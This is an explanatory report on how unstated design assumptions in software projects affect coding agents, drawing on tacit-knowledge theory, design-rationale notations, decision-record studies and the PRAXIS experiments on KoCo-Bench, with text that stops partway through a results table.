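# Making implicit design assumptions explicit for coding agents and the people who work with them

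## What developers leave unsaid and what a coding agent can see

A design assumption is a condition or team decision that a change must respect to fit an existing software system. It may concern the unit in which the program stores money, the only module allowed to write to the database, or a library the team tried and abandoned. Developers who have worked on a system together share many such assumptions but write down only some of them. An assumption is implicit when the description of a programming task leaves it out, even if someone wrote it down elsewhere.

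Unstated assumptions matter more now that developers use coding agents. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task finished. It works from a short request and whatever it reads in the project, so it may never come across what the team takes for granted.

In an invented example, an online shop stores every price as a whole number of cents. The developers chose this years ago because whole numbers add up exactly, while decimal fractions can pick up small errors in a computer's binary arithmetic, and because every part of the program can then add amounts without converting them. Someone asks an agent to add gift cards. The agent creates a database table in which a 25-dollar card has the balance 25.00, and its code converts to cents when a customer pays. Its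 tests buy a 25-dollar card, spend 10 dollars, and check that 15 remain. The agent's change has already broken the design, but the code runs, all the old and new tests pass, and no customer notices anything. Some months later, a developer writes a report that adds up what the shop owes its customers. She trusts that amounts in the database are in cents, so her total counts each 25-dollar card as 25 cents.

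### Knowledge that people do not tell, or cannot

The shop's developers had tacit knowledge that the agent lacked. Tacit knowledge is what people know and act on but have not put into words, or cannot. The term goes back to the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a familiar face in a crowd but usually cannot explain how.

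Polanyi's earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the reasoning behind the slogan. A cyclist makes many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride as a whole. He cannot list them, and he rides worse if he turns his full attention to them. Medical diagnosis is similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the student still has to learn at the bedside, under a teacher, what they look like in a patient. Teachers do pass skills on, but Polanyi argues that their instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by an intelligent effort of his own. In closing it, the pupil discovers what the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi also grants that breaking a skill into its parts can help in training, although nobody acquires the skill from the parts alone.

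The slogan is ambiguous. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work in this tradition, asks whether the untold part can never be put into words, or whether people merely cannot put all of it into words at once. The answer matters to a software team because, in the second case, the team can expect to make progress by adding to its documents.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life, and a person picks it up by taking part. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins explains that the relational kind is tacit "for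 no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or the person who knows may not realise what the other needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". He sees no way at present to make the collective kind explicit. One of his examples is a martial artist who could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat. That would work, and only the group's shared criteria make it a wrong move.

The shop's rule about cents is relational. It fits in one sentence, but nobody thought to say it. A team's sense of how much duplicated code to tolerate, or when to make an exception to an old rule, seems closer to the collective kind, and a written rule will probably capture only part of it. The two kinds feel alike to someone who lacks them. Collins observes that all three kinds mostly occur together. He adds that until somebody puts the relational kind into words, a learner has to acquire it like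 the others, through contact with people who have it.

His best-known case concerns a new type of laser, which laboratories in the United States had already built when he visited British groups trying to copy it in the 1970s. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his finding that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, published or not, and that everyone who succeeded had talked to someone who knew how. Early builders got the length of one electrical lead right by copying existing lasers, without knowing that the length mattered. The essay objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge, since apparently nobody had the knowledge. The objection seems fair, and the same thing happens in software, where a pattern in the code can meet a requirement that no living developer could state. Anyone who copies the pattern meets the requirement by luck, and may violate it later by tidying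 the code.

### Naur on what documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur applied a related idea to programs. He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur held that this knowledge goes beyond any documentation in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and respond to a new demand by seeing which existing facilities it resembles. He thought no list of criteria could capture that resemblance.

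His main evidence is a story about a good compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated program text, much written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B's plans ignored facilities already built into the compiler and added patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

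The documentation described at length the facilities that group B overlooked. Group B had trouble seeing that the text applied to their problem, and more documentation would not obviously fix that.

Naur concluded that a new programmer has to work closely with people who already have the program's theory. He argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, and that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the program's text and solve the problem afresh.

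Naur's conclusion goes further than his evidence. He had two cases, from his own experience or from people close to the work, and no comparison with a team that had better documents or none. In the compiler case, group B succeeded in the short run, building the compiler it wanted with the papers and some advice. In the second case, a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines for industrial plants, specialists diagnosed faults using both their own knowledge and the annotated program text, so the text did help.

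Even if Naur is right that documents cannot carry a whole theory, they may still carry a useful part of it. Collins allows that people can make relational knowledge explicit "a bit at a time", and preventing the gift-card mistake would have taken only one such bit. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a larger attempt at Yahoo, which packaged its internal procedures and rules into 87 "skills", small bundles of instructions that an agent can load when a task calls for them. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This supports the view that partial transfer is useful to engineers. It doesn't show whether the agents broke fewer design assumptions, because the survey covered the engineers' experience, not their code.

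### How an agent works on a repository

How much of what developers write down reaches an agent depends on how the agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's Codex, the harness, which is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, standing instructions gathered from several sources, the current folder and the type of command line, and finally the user's request, but not the project's source code.

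The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model writes its final message, which is usually a report that the work is done and sometimes a question.

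Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop in three overlapping phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. When a user starts Claude Code in a project's folder, it can open any file there, run any command the user could run, and look at the recent history of changes. It also loads an instruction file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in which people leave standing instructions for agents. The agent can therefore access almost everything in the repository (the project's files and their recorded history), but at the start it has loaded almost none of it.

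After that, the model's searches determine what the agent reads. In the gift-card task, sensible searches would include "checkout", "payment" and "balance". Those might turn up a column named `price_cents`, from which a capable model might infer that prices are stored in cents. But nothing in the request points to a comment about currency units in a three-year-old review thread on another server.

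Each session starts with an empty context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Anthropic names two things that carry over between sessions, the instruction files and the notes that Claude Code saves for itself from users' corrections and preferences. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' main file load at the start. When the window fills up during a session, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A developer who explains the cents rule in the chat may therefore have to explain it again in the same session.

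Some of what an agent needs to know was never written down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to a software engineering conference, Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which one could infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often do not consciously articulate. She says AI tools work from the "digital shadows" of a project. She reports that several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to discover a system's architecture from its code. The tools largely recovered the modules, their interactions and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led developers to that structure. Stronger models may well do better where the developers' reasons left traces, but they have no additional evidence to work from where developers only talked about those reasons.

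### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

In the verifying phase, an agent often runs the project's tests, which execute the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. When a test fails, the agent adds the output to the prompt so the model can try to fix the problem. If no test covers a broken assumption, the model gets no feedback about it, and the loop ends as it would have if the design were sound.

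Long before this, Naur had argued more generally that programmers can usually make a desired change in many ways, all of them correct in the program's outward behaviour. Some extend the existing design naturally, and others are patches added onto it. As with the gift cards, the program's behaviour on the day of the change doesn't show which kind it was, because the difference lies in how hard the next change will be or what the next developer will wrongly assume.

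Tests can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the code they check. Shaw retells an example from Nancy Leveson's work on software safety, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was that after a fault the program should leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the words to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left the setting alone, and the reactor overheated. A test based on the programmers' reading would have passed. An agent that writes both the code and its tests runs the same risk, as with the gift-card tests, which count in dollars because the gift-card code does.

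A team can write a test for a design assumption, such as one that fails whenever a money column holds anything but whole numbers, but only if someone has noticed the assumption and thought it worth testing. Naur and Shaw argue from individual cases, and neither counts how often working code breaks a design. Counting this requires two separate measures. Functional success is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes the tests. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules or decisions that the agent's work satisfies, and each study defines "applicable" in its own way.

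### The agent and the new colleague

A newly hired developer lacks much of the same knowledge as a coding agent. Bakal writes that both guess, break a rule that nobody mentioned, are corrected by a senior engineer and then run into the next unknown rule. This takes a person weeks or months but happens to an agent within one conversation, where each failed attempt and correction also uses up room in the context window. Bakal adds that open-source projects should be easier for agents than company code, because open-source projects more often have their rules in the repository and the models trained mostly on public code.

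The new colleague can get out of the cycle by talking to people. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) worked with ten junior and ten senior engineers and found that the juniors valued AI for basic questions but still relied on talking to people to understand context more deeply. The sample is small, but the finding agrees with what Naur and Collins would predict.

Agents can ask questions too. Claude Code has a tool for it, and Bolin notes that a turn in Codex may end with a follow-up question. But the question normally goes only to the person who assigned the task, who may not know the answer. A harder limit is that someone has to suspect there is something to ask. Because of what Collins calls mismatched saliences, the agent has no cue to ask about units of money, and the developer has no idea that they need mentioning. Human newcomers learn unstated assumptions partly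 by accident, when they overhear an argument or watch a colleague reject someone else's change, and they still remember them a month later.

### Where an assumption can sit

So it matters for an agent where a team has left an assumption. The table shows the invented cents rule in seven places, ordered from least to most explicit.

| Place | The cents rule in that place | How an agent can come upon it |
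|---|---|---|
| Developers' heads | Two senior developers would object on sight | A person answers a question or corrects the result |
| Discussion threads | A reviewer once wrote "amounts are in cents here" | It searches old threads, if it has access to them |
| Code patterns | Existing columns hold whole numbers and have names ending in `_cents` | It reads neighbouring code and infers the rule |
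| Project documents | The contribution guide has a line on money | It opens the guide |
| Decision records | A short document gives the choice of cents, its context and its consequences | It finds and opens the right record |
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md has the line "Store all amounts as whole cents" | The harness loads the file into the prompt |
| Automatic checks | A script rejects any money column of another type | The check fails and its output enters the loop |

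The same rule can appear in several of these places, and the versions can become inconsistent. Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic describes instruction files as context that shapes what Claude does. For actions that must always be blocked, it advises users to use a hook, a script that the harness runs before the action. The report next describes earlier attempts by developers to record the reasons for their designs, when only other people would read them. It then covers the experiments and field studies in the order of the table, from unwritten assumptions to automatic checks.

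## Recording design reasons before coding agents

In the early 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build Aesop, a program that generates design tools for software architects. The group decided to combine four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for notifying tools of events, and a mechanism for calling procedures in another program. All four were in C or C++, came with source code, and had been used in several earlier projects. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, recall that the group expected the work to take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting prototype was slow, bulky and hard to maintain.

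The packages had seemed to work in the group's initial tests and caused trouble only in combination. Garlan and colleagues trace nearly all of this trouble to conflicting assumptions that each package's developers had made about the surrounding system, mostly without stating them. They call the problem architectural mismatch and sort the assumptions into four kinds:

- Some assumptions concern the components, the parts that compute or store things. Three of the packages had their own event loop, the code that waits for something to happen and then decides what runs next. The loops were incompatible, so the group had to work out how one of them functioned and rewrite it to check for another package's events.
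- Others concern the connectors, through which components communicate. One package passed data as structures of the C language and another as plain text, while Aesop's tools mostly handled references to objects. The group wrote translation code, which then ran on every call to the database and became the worst bottleneck.
- A third kind concerns the overall structure. The database's developers had expected the tools around it to work independently, so the database blocked simultaneous access as a conflict. Aesop's tools were supposed to hand work to one another, and the group had to build its own layer on top to allow it.
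- The last kind concerns the construction process. Several packages generated code, on the assumption that the rest of the program was ordinary code that would not itself come out of a generator. The group had to run the generators in a particular order, and small changes forced it to rebuild most of the system.

This is one project, described by the people who ran it, and software projects overrun for many reasons. The diagnosis is more convincing than the size of the overrun, because the paper identifies the assumption behind each conflict and the repair. Garlan and colleagues wanted developers to make such assumptions explicit. They conceded that documentation would not remove a mismatch, but thought it would let designers find one early. They also thought that engineers lacked the vocabulary to describe these assumptions, since programmers can document a procedure's expected input but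 have no comparable convention for "this package must control the event loop". Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom wrote in a 2009 follow-up, also called *Architectural Mismatch*, that the problem remained an important concern, although software had changed dramatically.

### One decision in four notations

By then, other researchers had spent decades trying to record design rationale, meaning the reasons for a design choice, including rejected alternatives and assumptions. The online shop's rule about cents can show how their notations differ.

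Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel introduced the oldest, the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), in 1970. Despite its name, IBIS is a method, not a computer program (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, 1996). A team writes down a question, called an issue, then the proposed answers, called positions, and the arguments for and against each position. The team's choice is called the resolution. In the shop, the issue is how to store amounts of money. One position is whole cents and another is dollars with two decimals. Someone argues for cents because whole numbers add up exactly and no part of the program has to convert. Someone else argues for dollars because staff who look directly into the database may read 2500 as 2,500 dollars. The team chooses cents and links this issue to related ones, such as how to round a discount.

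Rittel meant IBIS for controversial questions and left out the others, which he called trivial issues, according to Dutoit, McCall and colleagues in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*. This is a serious gap for implicit assumptions, because people are least likely to write down what nobody disputes. If the shop's founders had all agreed on cents within a minute, their IBIS record would not have included the decision. Raymond McCall's later version, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), covers every design question, debated or not, and shows which answers depend on which others. A PHI record is therefore much larger, typically 200 to 400 issues per project compared with 30 to 50 in Rittel's IBIS, according to Dutoit and colleagues.

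Allan MacLean and colleagues proposed Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) in 1991. In one of their examples, the question is how a program should display a scroll bar, and the options are to fix it permanently to the edge of the window or to show it only when the cursor gets there. QOC differs from IBIS mainly in how a team evaluates the options. The team has to name its criteria and link each option to them, positively if the option does well and negatively if it does badly. In the shop, whole cents would get positive links to "exact addition" and "no conversion between modules", and a negative link to "easy to read in the database". An IBIS record can contain the same considerations, but they are part of the text of the arguments, so it is harder to see whether the team judged every option by the same criteria.

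Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman published a template for architecture decisions in 2005. It has fields for the issue, the decision, its status, the positions considered, the argument, the implications and the assumptions. The shop's developers might write in the assumptions field that the shop sells only in US dollars and that no price is smaller than a cent. Neither statement is an argument for cents over dollars, so an IBIS or QOC record could easily omit both. If the shop later opens in Japan, where the yen has no cents, or starts to sell screws at half a cent each, a developer who reads the field will know to reconsider the decision.

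Michael Nygard's decision record, from 2011, is much shorter. It is a text file about a single decision, which developers keep in the repository next to the code. For the shop it could read:

> Record 7: Store amounts of money as whole cents
>
> Status: accepted
>
> Context: Several parts of the program add up prices, discounts and taxes. Decimal fractions can pick up small errors in binary arithmetic.
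>
> Decision: We will store every amount as a whole number of cents.
>
> Consequences: Amounts can be added without conversion. Pages that show a price must convert it to dollars. Anyone reading the database directly must know the unit.

When a team changes a decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. Nygard's format has no separate section for rejected options or assumptions, though a careful writer can put them under "context". In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) attribute the format's popularity to how easy it is to adopt, but consider it less expressive for moderately or highly complex decisions.

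### What happened in trials

Between 1970 and 1980, several teams tried IBIS in large organisations, including the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities and the West German parliament. Fischer and colleagues report that none of these systems got past the pilot stage. Each time, people concluded that the system did not serve the design work well enough. Fischer and colleagues doubted that this was a coincidence, because the efforts had lasted a decade and were mostly well funded.

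McCall, one of the "colleagues", and others then tested PHI informally with a few intensive users at a time. In 1984 they hired a physician to work full time on health care policy questions using MIKROPLIS, a computer system for PHI. In 11 weeks he produced a well-structured record equivalent to 500 single-spaced pages, which he thought he could not have done by other means. For him the record was the product, whereas other users wanted to design something else. MIKROPLIS did much of the secretarial work for them, but they still had to do the thinking and editing, which many considered too much effort for the immediate benefit.

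The most instructive trial took place in 1985 at the University of Colorado, where McCall taught two design courses of about 20 students each. The students had to design a shopping centre and record their reasons in PHI form as they went. This went well until they started to draw actual buildings, when getting them to document anything became "effectively impossible". To check that the teacher or project wasn't the cause, two other students, who didn't know what McCall suspected, documented a housing course taught by a well-known architect. They filled 175 pages about the work of a group of five, but once the group began to give the buildings a form, its members became unable or unwilling to talk to them.

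Fischer and colleagues conclude that designers make some decisions while constructing, and that they are not conscious of the reasons at the time. The trials were small and concerned buildings, but Polanyi describes much the same difficulty in a cyclist who rides worse when he attends to his own movements. The same may be true of programming. A developer who chooses to store money in cents while typing a database table definition is also constructing, and probably does not experience the choice as an issue with positions.

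In an industrial trial at the computer company NCR, a software development team also used IBIS to keep track of its decisions. Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic (1991), in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*, described the method, in which the team records its argument as it happens. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, including Conklin (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, later wrote of the "limited success" in industry of gIBIS, a graphical version of IBIS. That success encouraged Conklin to launch a commercial product, which a few organisations used heavily for long periods before it disappeared from the market. A trial like NCR's can show that a working team is able to keep such a record, but not how the project would have gone without one.

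The evidence on QOC comes partly from classrooms. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) cites a study by Jorgensen and Aboulafia, whose students made good use of QOC and found it very useful for organising and documenting a design, but less useful for communicating and reflecting. This falls somewhat short of what the notation's inventors had hoped, which was that QOC would improve how designers reason.

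In *The Value of Design Rationale Information* (2013), Davide Falessi and colleagues studied which parts of a design rationale people need for which tasks. In two controlled experiments with 75 master's students in total, the value of an item of information depended on its category, such as assumptions or related requirements, and within a category on the activity the student was carrying out. A record limited to the items that students required at least half of the time would contain about half the items of a full one, so a team that knows what its readers will do can write much less. The subjects were students working on exercises, and the experiments measured which information people needed, not whether teams with good records do less damage to their designs over the years.

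### Why people stopped writing

Researchers have given several explanations for these disappointing results. Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, pointed out that such software fails when some people do the work and others get the benefit. Buckingham Shum and colleagues apply this to design rationale, and think it unrealistic to expect designers to record their reasons to help an unknown person with an unknown task at an unknown time. Their remedy was to make the record useful immediately. A trained person mapped the discussion on a screen during a meeting, so that participants could see that the others had understood them. This works only if the team has such a person and holds its discussions in meetings.

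The notations also interrupt work. Suppose a developer says, "Let's use cents, decimals caused us trouble last time." Buckingham Shum studied software designers who were learning QOC and found that recording a remark like this involved four tasks. The developer has to separate the proposal from the reason, decide that the proposal is an option and the reason implies a criterion, give each a short and meaningful name, and link them to what is already on the page. Meanwhile, her colleagues have moved on to another topic. In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued that many systems fail because they require people to sort information into categories and relations before they know what the right categories are. Buckingham Shum and colleagues grant that this is extra work but consider part of it useful, since having to separate an idea from its reason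 can reveal that there was no reason.

Even a good record gets out of date. Dutoit and colleagues observe that a rationale is often hard to keep current because its many elements depend on one another. If the shop replaces whole cents with a decimal type, someone should also revisit the recorded decisions about rounding, refunds and reports. Nygard's format makes this easier because a dated record remains true as history even after the team supersedes it. But marking a decision "accepted" does not guarantee that the code still follows it, so a reader has to check the code.

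### Reasons written afterwards

People who cannot record their reasons while they design might do so later. David Parnas and Paul Clements made the classic case for this in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They argued that no real project derives its design step by step from its requirements, because customers do not know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during implementation, and people make mistakes and have favourite ideas. They still recommended that designers produce the documents that an ideal process would have produced, and correct them whenever the design changes. They compared this to publishing a tidy mathematical proof without the failed attempts that led to it. They also wanted the documents to list rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, because a maintainer will probably think of the same alternatives years later.

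This solves the interruption problem and suits readers, who rarely want to follow a discussion in its original order. Grudin's problem remains, since somebody still has to do the tidying for others. The tidy version may also replace the true reason with a more respectable one. Parnas and Clements relied on authors who had taken part in the decisions and could remember them.

A more radical option is not to record the reasons at all. Gruber and Russell, cited by Dutoit and colleagues, presented evidence that designers can often reconstruct the reasons for an old design from engineering data and models. They thought keeping such data might be more useful than keeping the rationale, because nobody can foresee every question a later reader will have. Reconstruction depends on whether a reason left traces, as in Shaw's finding about tools that recover an architecture from code.

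### Decision records on GitHub

Nygard's short format was the first to spread widely among projects not run by researchers. The best figures on the use of decision records come from *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Georg Buchgeher and colleagues, 2023). *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Buchgeher's team searched GitHub for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had "arch", "adr", "design" or "decision" in their path. After removing false hits and duplicates by hand, the team had 921 repositories with at least one decision record. Adoption was low but rising, and about half of the repositories had only one to five records. Where projects kept records systematically, a team usually did the work rather than a single architect.

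Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, cleaned the same collection and kept 750 repositories with more than 4,500 records, an average of about six each. Fewer than 2% of the repositories had more than 25. Gupta and colleagues think the low numbers show that many teams try the practice and give it up. Their explanation, which is in line with Grudin's argument, is that the architect has to do the work of writing the record immediately, while later maintainers get most of the benefit.

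A low count may mean that a team gave up, but it does not prove it, because many of the projects are tiny. Of the 882 repositories that were still available when Su and colleagues downloaded them, half had about 5,200 lines of code or fewer, and a quarter had about 700 or fewer. A program of 700 lines may have only two decisions worth recording. The 166 projects that Su and colleagues selected for their size and long history held 1,838 record files, about 11 each. That average is not strictly comparable with the one from Gupta and colleagues, who had excluded empty files and templates, but a higher average is what one would expect if larger projects have more to record. The search would also have missed records in wikis or other file formats.

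Su and colleagues' selection also gives a hint about upkeep. Of the 1,235 files in the 2022 collection that followed a recognisable template, they found only 980 in the same place a few years later. The other fifth had moved, changed name or disappeared. A renamed file may still be accurate, but code comments that use its old name no longer point to it.

### What changes when an agent reads or drafts the records

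Coding agents greatly reduce the effort of writing down design reasons. In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues led a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference on software patterns. Several participants said that documenting decisions was one of their most common and least controversial uses of AI. They let the model write the record but insisted that a person judge the reasons. The participants had volunteered, and 12 of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire held academic posts, so this is weak evidence about the industry. But they described sorting, naming and formatting, which is close to the work that Buckingham Shum's designers struggled with and that MIKROPLIS left to its users. An agent can write up a remark about cents as an option and a criterion after the meeting, so nobody has to interrupt the discussion to record it.

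Agents also affect Grudin's imbalance, because they can make records useful to the people who write them. One participant in the discussion said that agents "have a memory of a one-day fly", and that decision records help to make up for it. A developer who writes the record about cents on Monday may benefit from it herself on Tuesday, when she asks an agent to add gift cards. This should give people a better reason to write records than altruism did, provided that the agent opens the record and recognizes that it applies to gift cards. Naur's group B had the relevant documentation but failed to see that it applied. A later section covers experiments that supply such records to agents.

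Language models also make it less work to keep design records up to date, though they help more with some decisions than others. Su and colleagues had language models compare the 980 records with the code. The models were accurate when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, and less so when it was implicit or depended on how the organisation deployed the software. The models were small, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, and current ones would probably do better. But even a stronger model cannot confirm from the code alone that, for example, the finance department has agreed to reconcile accounts every night.

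The reasons still have to come from someone who knows them. Gupta and colleagues had models draft records from a title and some earlier records, and measured how closely the drafts resembled what people had written. A draft can score well on this measure without giving the actual reason. Asked why the shop stores cents, a model will very likely mention the errors of binary arithmetic, because that is the usual reason. If the real reason was that the shop's payment processor accepted only whole cents, the draft would be just as persuasive, but developers who later switched processors would not realise that they could reconsider the choice. Parnas and Clements's method of writing the reasons afterwards depends on how much the writer knows about what happened, and an agent that arrives years later would have only the surviving traces to go on.

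Someone also has to notice that there is a decision to record. An agent can help by asking. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that uses the structure of QOC to ask a programmer design questions before the agent writes code. But the developers of Aesop's four packages had little reason to write down which event loop was in control, because each package had only one. An agent documenting a single package might well leave it out for the same reason. It would have a better chance of noticing the assumption if someone gave it all four packages before the project began and asked where their assumptions conflicted.

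## Contracts between components that nobody wrote down

Aesop's four packages came from different developers, so their conflicting assumptions are unsurprising. But components within a single project can also depend on unwritten agreements. One component prepares data in a certain way because another needs it that way, and the program works because the same people wrote both. Programmers call such an agreement a contract, even if nobody wrote it down. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents break these contracts and built a system in which an agent discovers the contracts by rewriting parts of the project for practice.

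### Failures on KoCo-Bench

Their main test was KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had introduced earlier in the year in *KOCO-BENCH*. Xue Jiang is the first author of both papers. The benchmark contains 131 functions from real projects, mostly AI software built on frameworks so new that models had probably seen little of them in training. The agent gets a description of a function and the rest of the project, and must write the missing code. A task counts as solved only if the code passes all its tests, about nine per function. Where a project had no suitable tests, the benchmark's developers ran the original function and recorded its outputs as the correct ones. For functions without explicit inputs and outputs, the tests check which other functions the code calls, and in what order. A function can therefore match its description and still fail because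 it differs from the original.

With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the open-source coding agent OpenHands solved 25 of the 131 tasks (19.1%). When Jiang and colleagues gave it the source code of everything that the original function depended on, it solved about five more, a relative gain of 19.9%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about those dependencies. Adding the summaries brought only another 4.8%, or one or two tasks.

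So finding the right files was only a small part of the problem. After examining the failures by hand, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the agent lacked tacit knowledge, meaning the business rules, contracts and conventions that developers absorb by working on a project. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, because the model may also have been too weak to use what it had. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It examines near misses in other projects, where the agent's code failed between one and four tests, and attributes them to a lack of skill. In one case, the agent knew the rule from the code but implemented the check incorrectly.

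### A function that ran and failed every test

The best evidence for the diagnosis is a task in which the agent had all the dependencies and its own summaries. The project answers questions by finding relevant passages in a collection of documents and giving them to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning. It then converts the user's question the same way and looks for the chunks with the most similar embeddings.

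The agent had to write `_create_rag_instance`, a factory method that sets up the question-answering engine and returns it ready for use. The agent built the configuration, defined the functions the engine uses to call a language model and a vision model, handled an optional component that re-sorts search results, and returned the engine. The code ran without error but passed none of the tests because two steps were missing.

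In one case, the agent sent each chunk straight to the embedding service, whereas the original first inserts the chunk into the project's retrieval prompt template, a standard wording with a gap for the text. Another part of the project inserts users' questions into the same template. If only the questions go through it, the embeddings of the questions and chunks are no longer properly comparable, and the search gets worse.

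The other concerned the callback function that calls the language model. The agent passed it to the engine, which was all the engine needed. The original also registers it with a shared object, `llm_router`, because the stage that breaks questions into parts and the stage that composes the answers both look up their model there. If no callback is registered, those stages use a default model without reporting a problem.

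Neither omission could crash the program, since the embedding service accepts any text and the router has a fallback. The tests could expose both omissions because they compare the new function's behaviour with the original's. An agent writing such a method for the first time would have no original to compare it with, and the only symptom would probably be somewhat worse answers for users.

KoCo-Bench tried to rule out gaps in its task descriptions by having an agent attempt each task to expose ambiguities, after which people revised the description until they judged it clear and complete. The description of the factory method still mentioned neither contract. An agent can report an ambiguous instruction, but this description had none to report about the template or the router because it didn't mention them.

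Another KoCo-Bench failure closely resembles the gift card example from the online shop. In a project for training language models, the variable `rm_scores` holds a score for every token (a small piece of text), while `acc` holds one score for a whole answer. A model being tested lacked this information and combined the two as if they were the same kind of quantity.

### Whether the agent notices a gap

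Jiang and colleagues also read the record of the agent's work on the factory method and found that the agent had never looked for either contract. Its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap. They concluded that agents do not recognise when they lack this kind of knowledge, so a better search tool would be of limited use.

Whether an agent notices missing information depends partly on the model, at least when the gap is visible. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes trials in which experimenters gave agents a task but withheld every fact it required. Claude Opus stopped and reported the problem in all eight of its trials, Claude Fable in six of eight, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, Claude Haiku in one, and GPT-5 never. An agent can discover a missing file as it works, but no file was missing from the RAG project. A model that reliably reports missing files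 may be no better at suspecting an assumption that nobody wrote down.

### Learning by rewriting existing functions

Since the agent does not know what to ask, Jiang and colleagues have it make its mistakes in advance, on functions for which a working version exists. Their system, PRAXIS, does this in five steps:

1. A language model and an analysis of the code select functions for practice. They favour functions that contain business rules, that many others call, or that call many others. The functions used in the evaluation are off limits.
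2. The system deletes the body of a function, and the agent writes it again from a description.
3. The system runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every input for which the outputs differ. The agent gets up to three rounds of revision. If differences remain, it sees the original.
4. The agent turns what it learned into knowledge units. Each has a trigger (when the unit applies), the rule itself, the evidence for it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
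5. The system attaches each unit to its function in a dependency graph, a map of which functions call each other or use each other's data. It also copies the unit to connected functions, up to four links away, if a language model judges it relevant there.

When the agent works on a real task, it starts with the units attached to functions that call the one it has to write. Then, whenever it searches, opens or edits code, the harness adds the units for that code to the result if their confidence is at least 0.7. In the RAG project, the agent might practise on the stage that breaks up questions and learn that this stage gets its model from the router. That unit could propagate through the router to the factory method, where an agent writing the method would see it without having to search for it.

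If several units express the same rule, the system merges them and raises the confidence. Two units with a confidence of 0.7 each become one with a confidence of 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91. This formula is right if their errors are independent. But the same model wrote both units, possibly from the same misleading code, so the merged confidence may be too high.

### Results with different models

With PRAXIS, the agent solved 42 of the 131 tasks instead of 25. The best competing system solved 36. The table shows the results for every combination that Jiang and colleagues tried, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks.

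| Agent and model | Solved without PRAXIS | Solved with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 (19.1%) | 42 (32.1%) |
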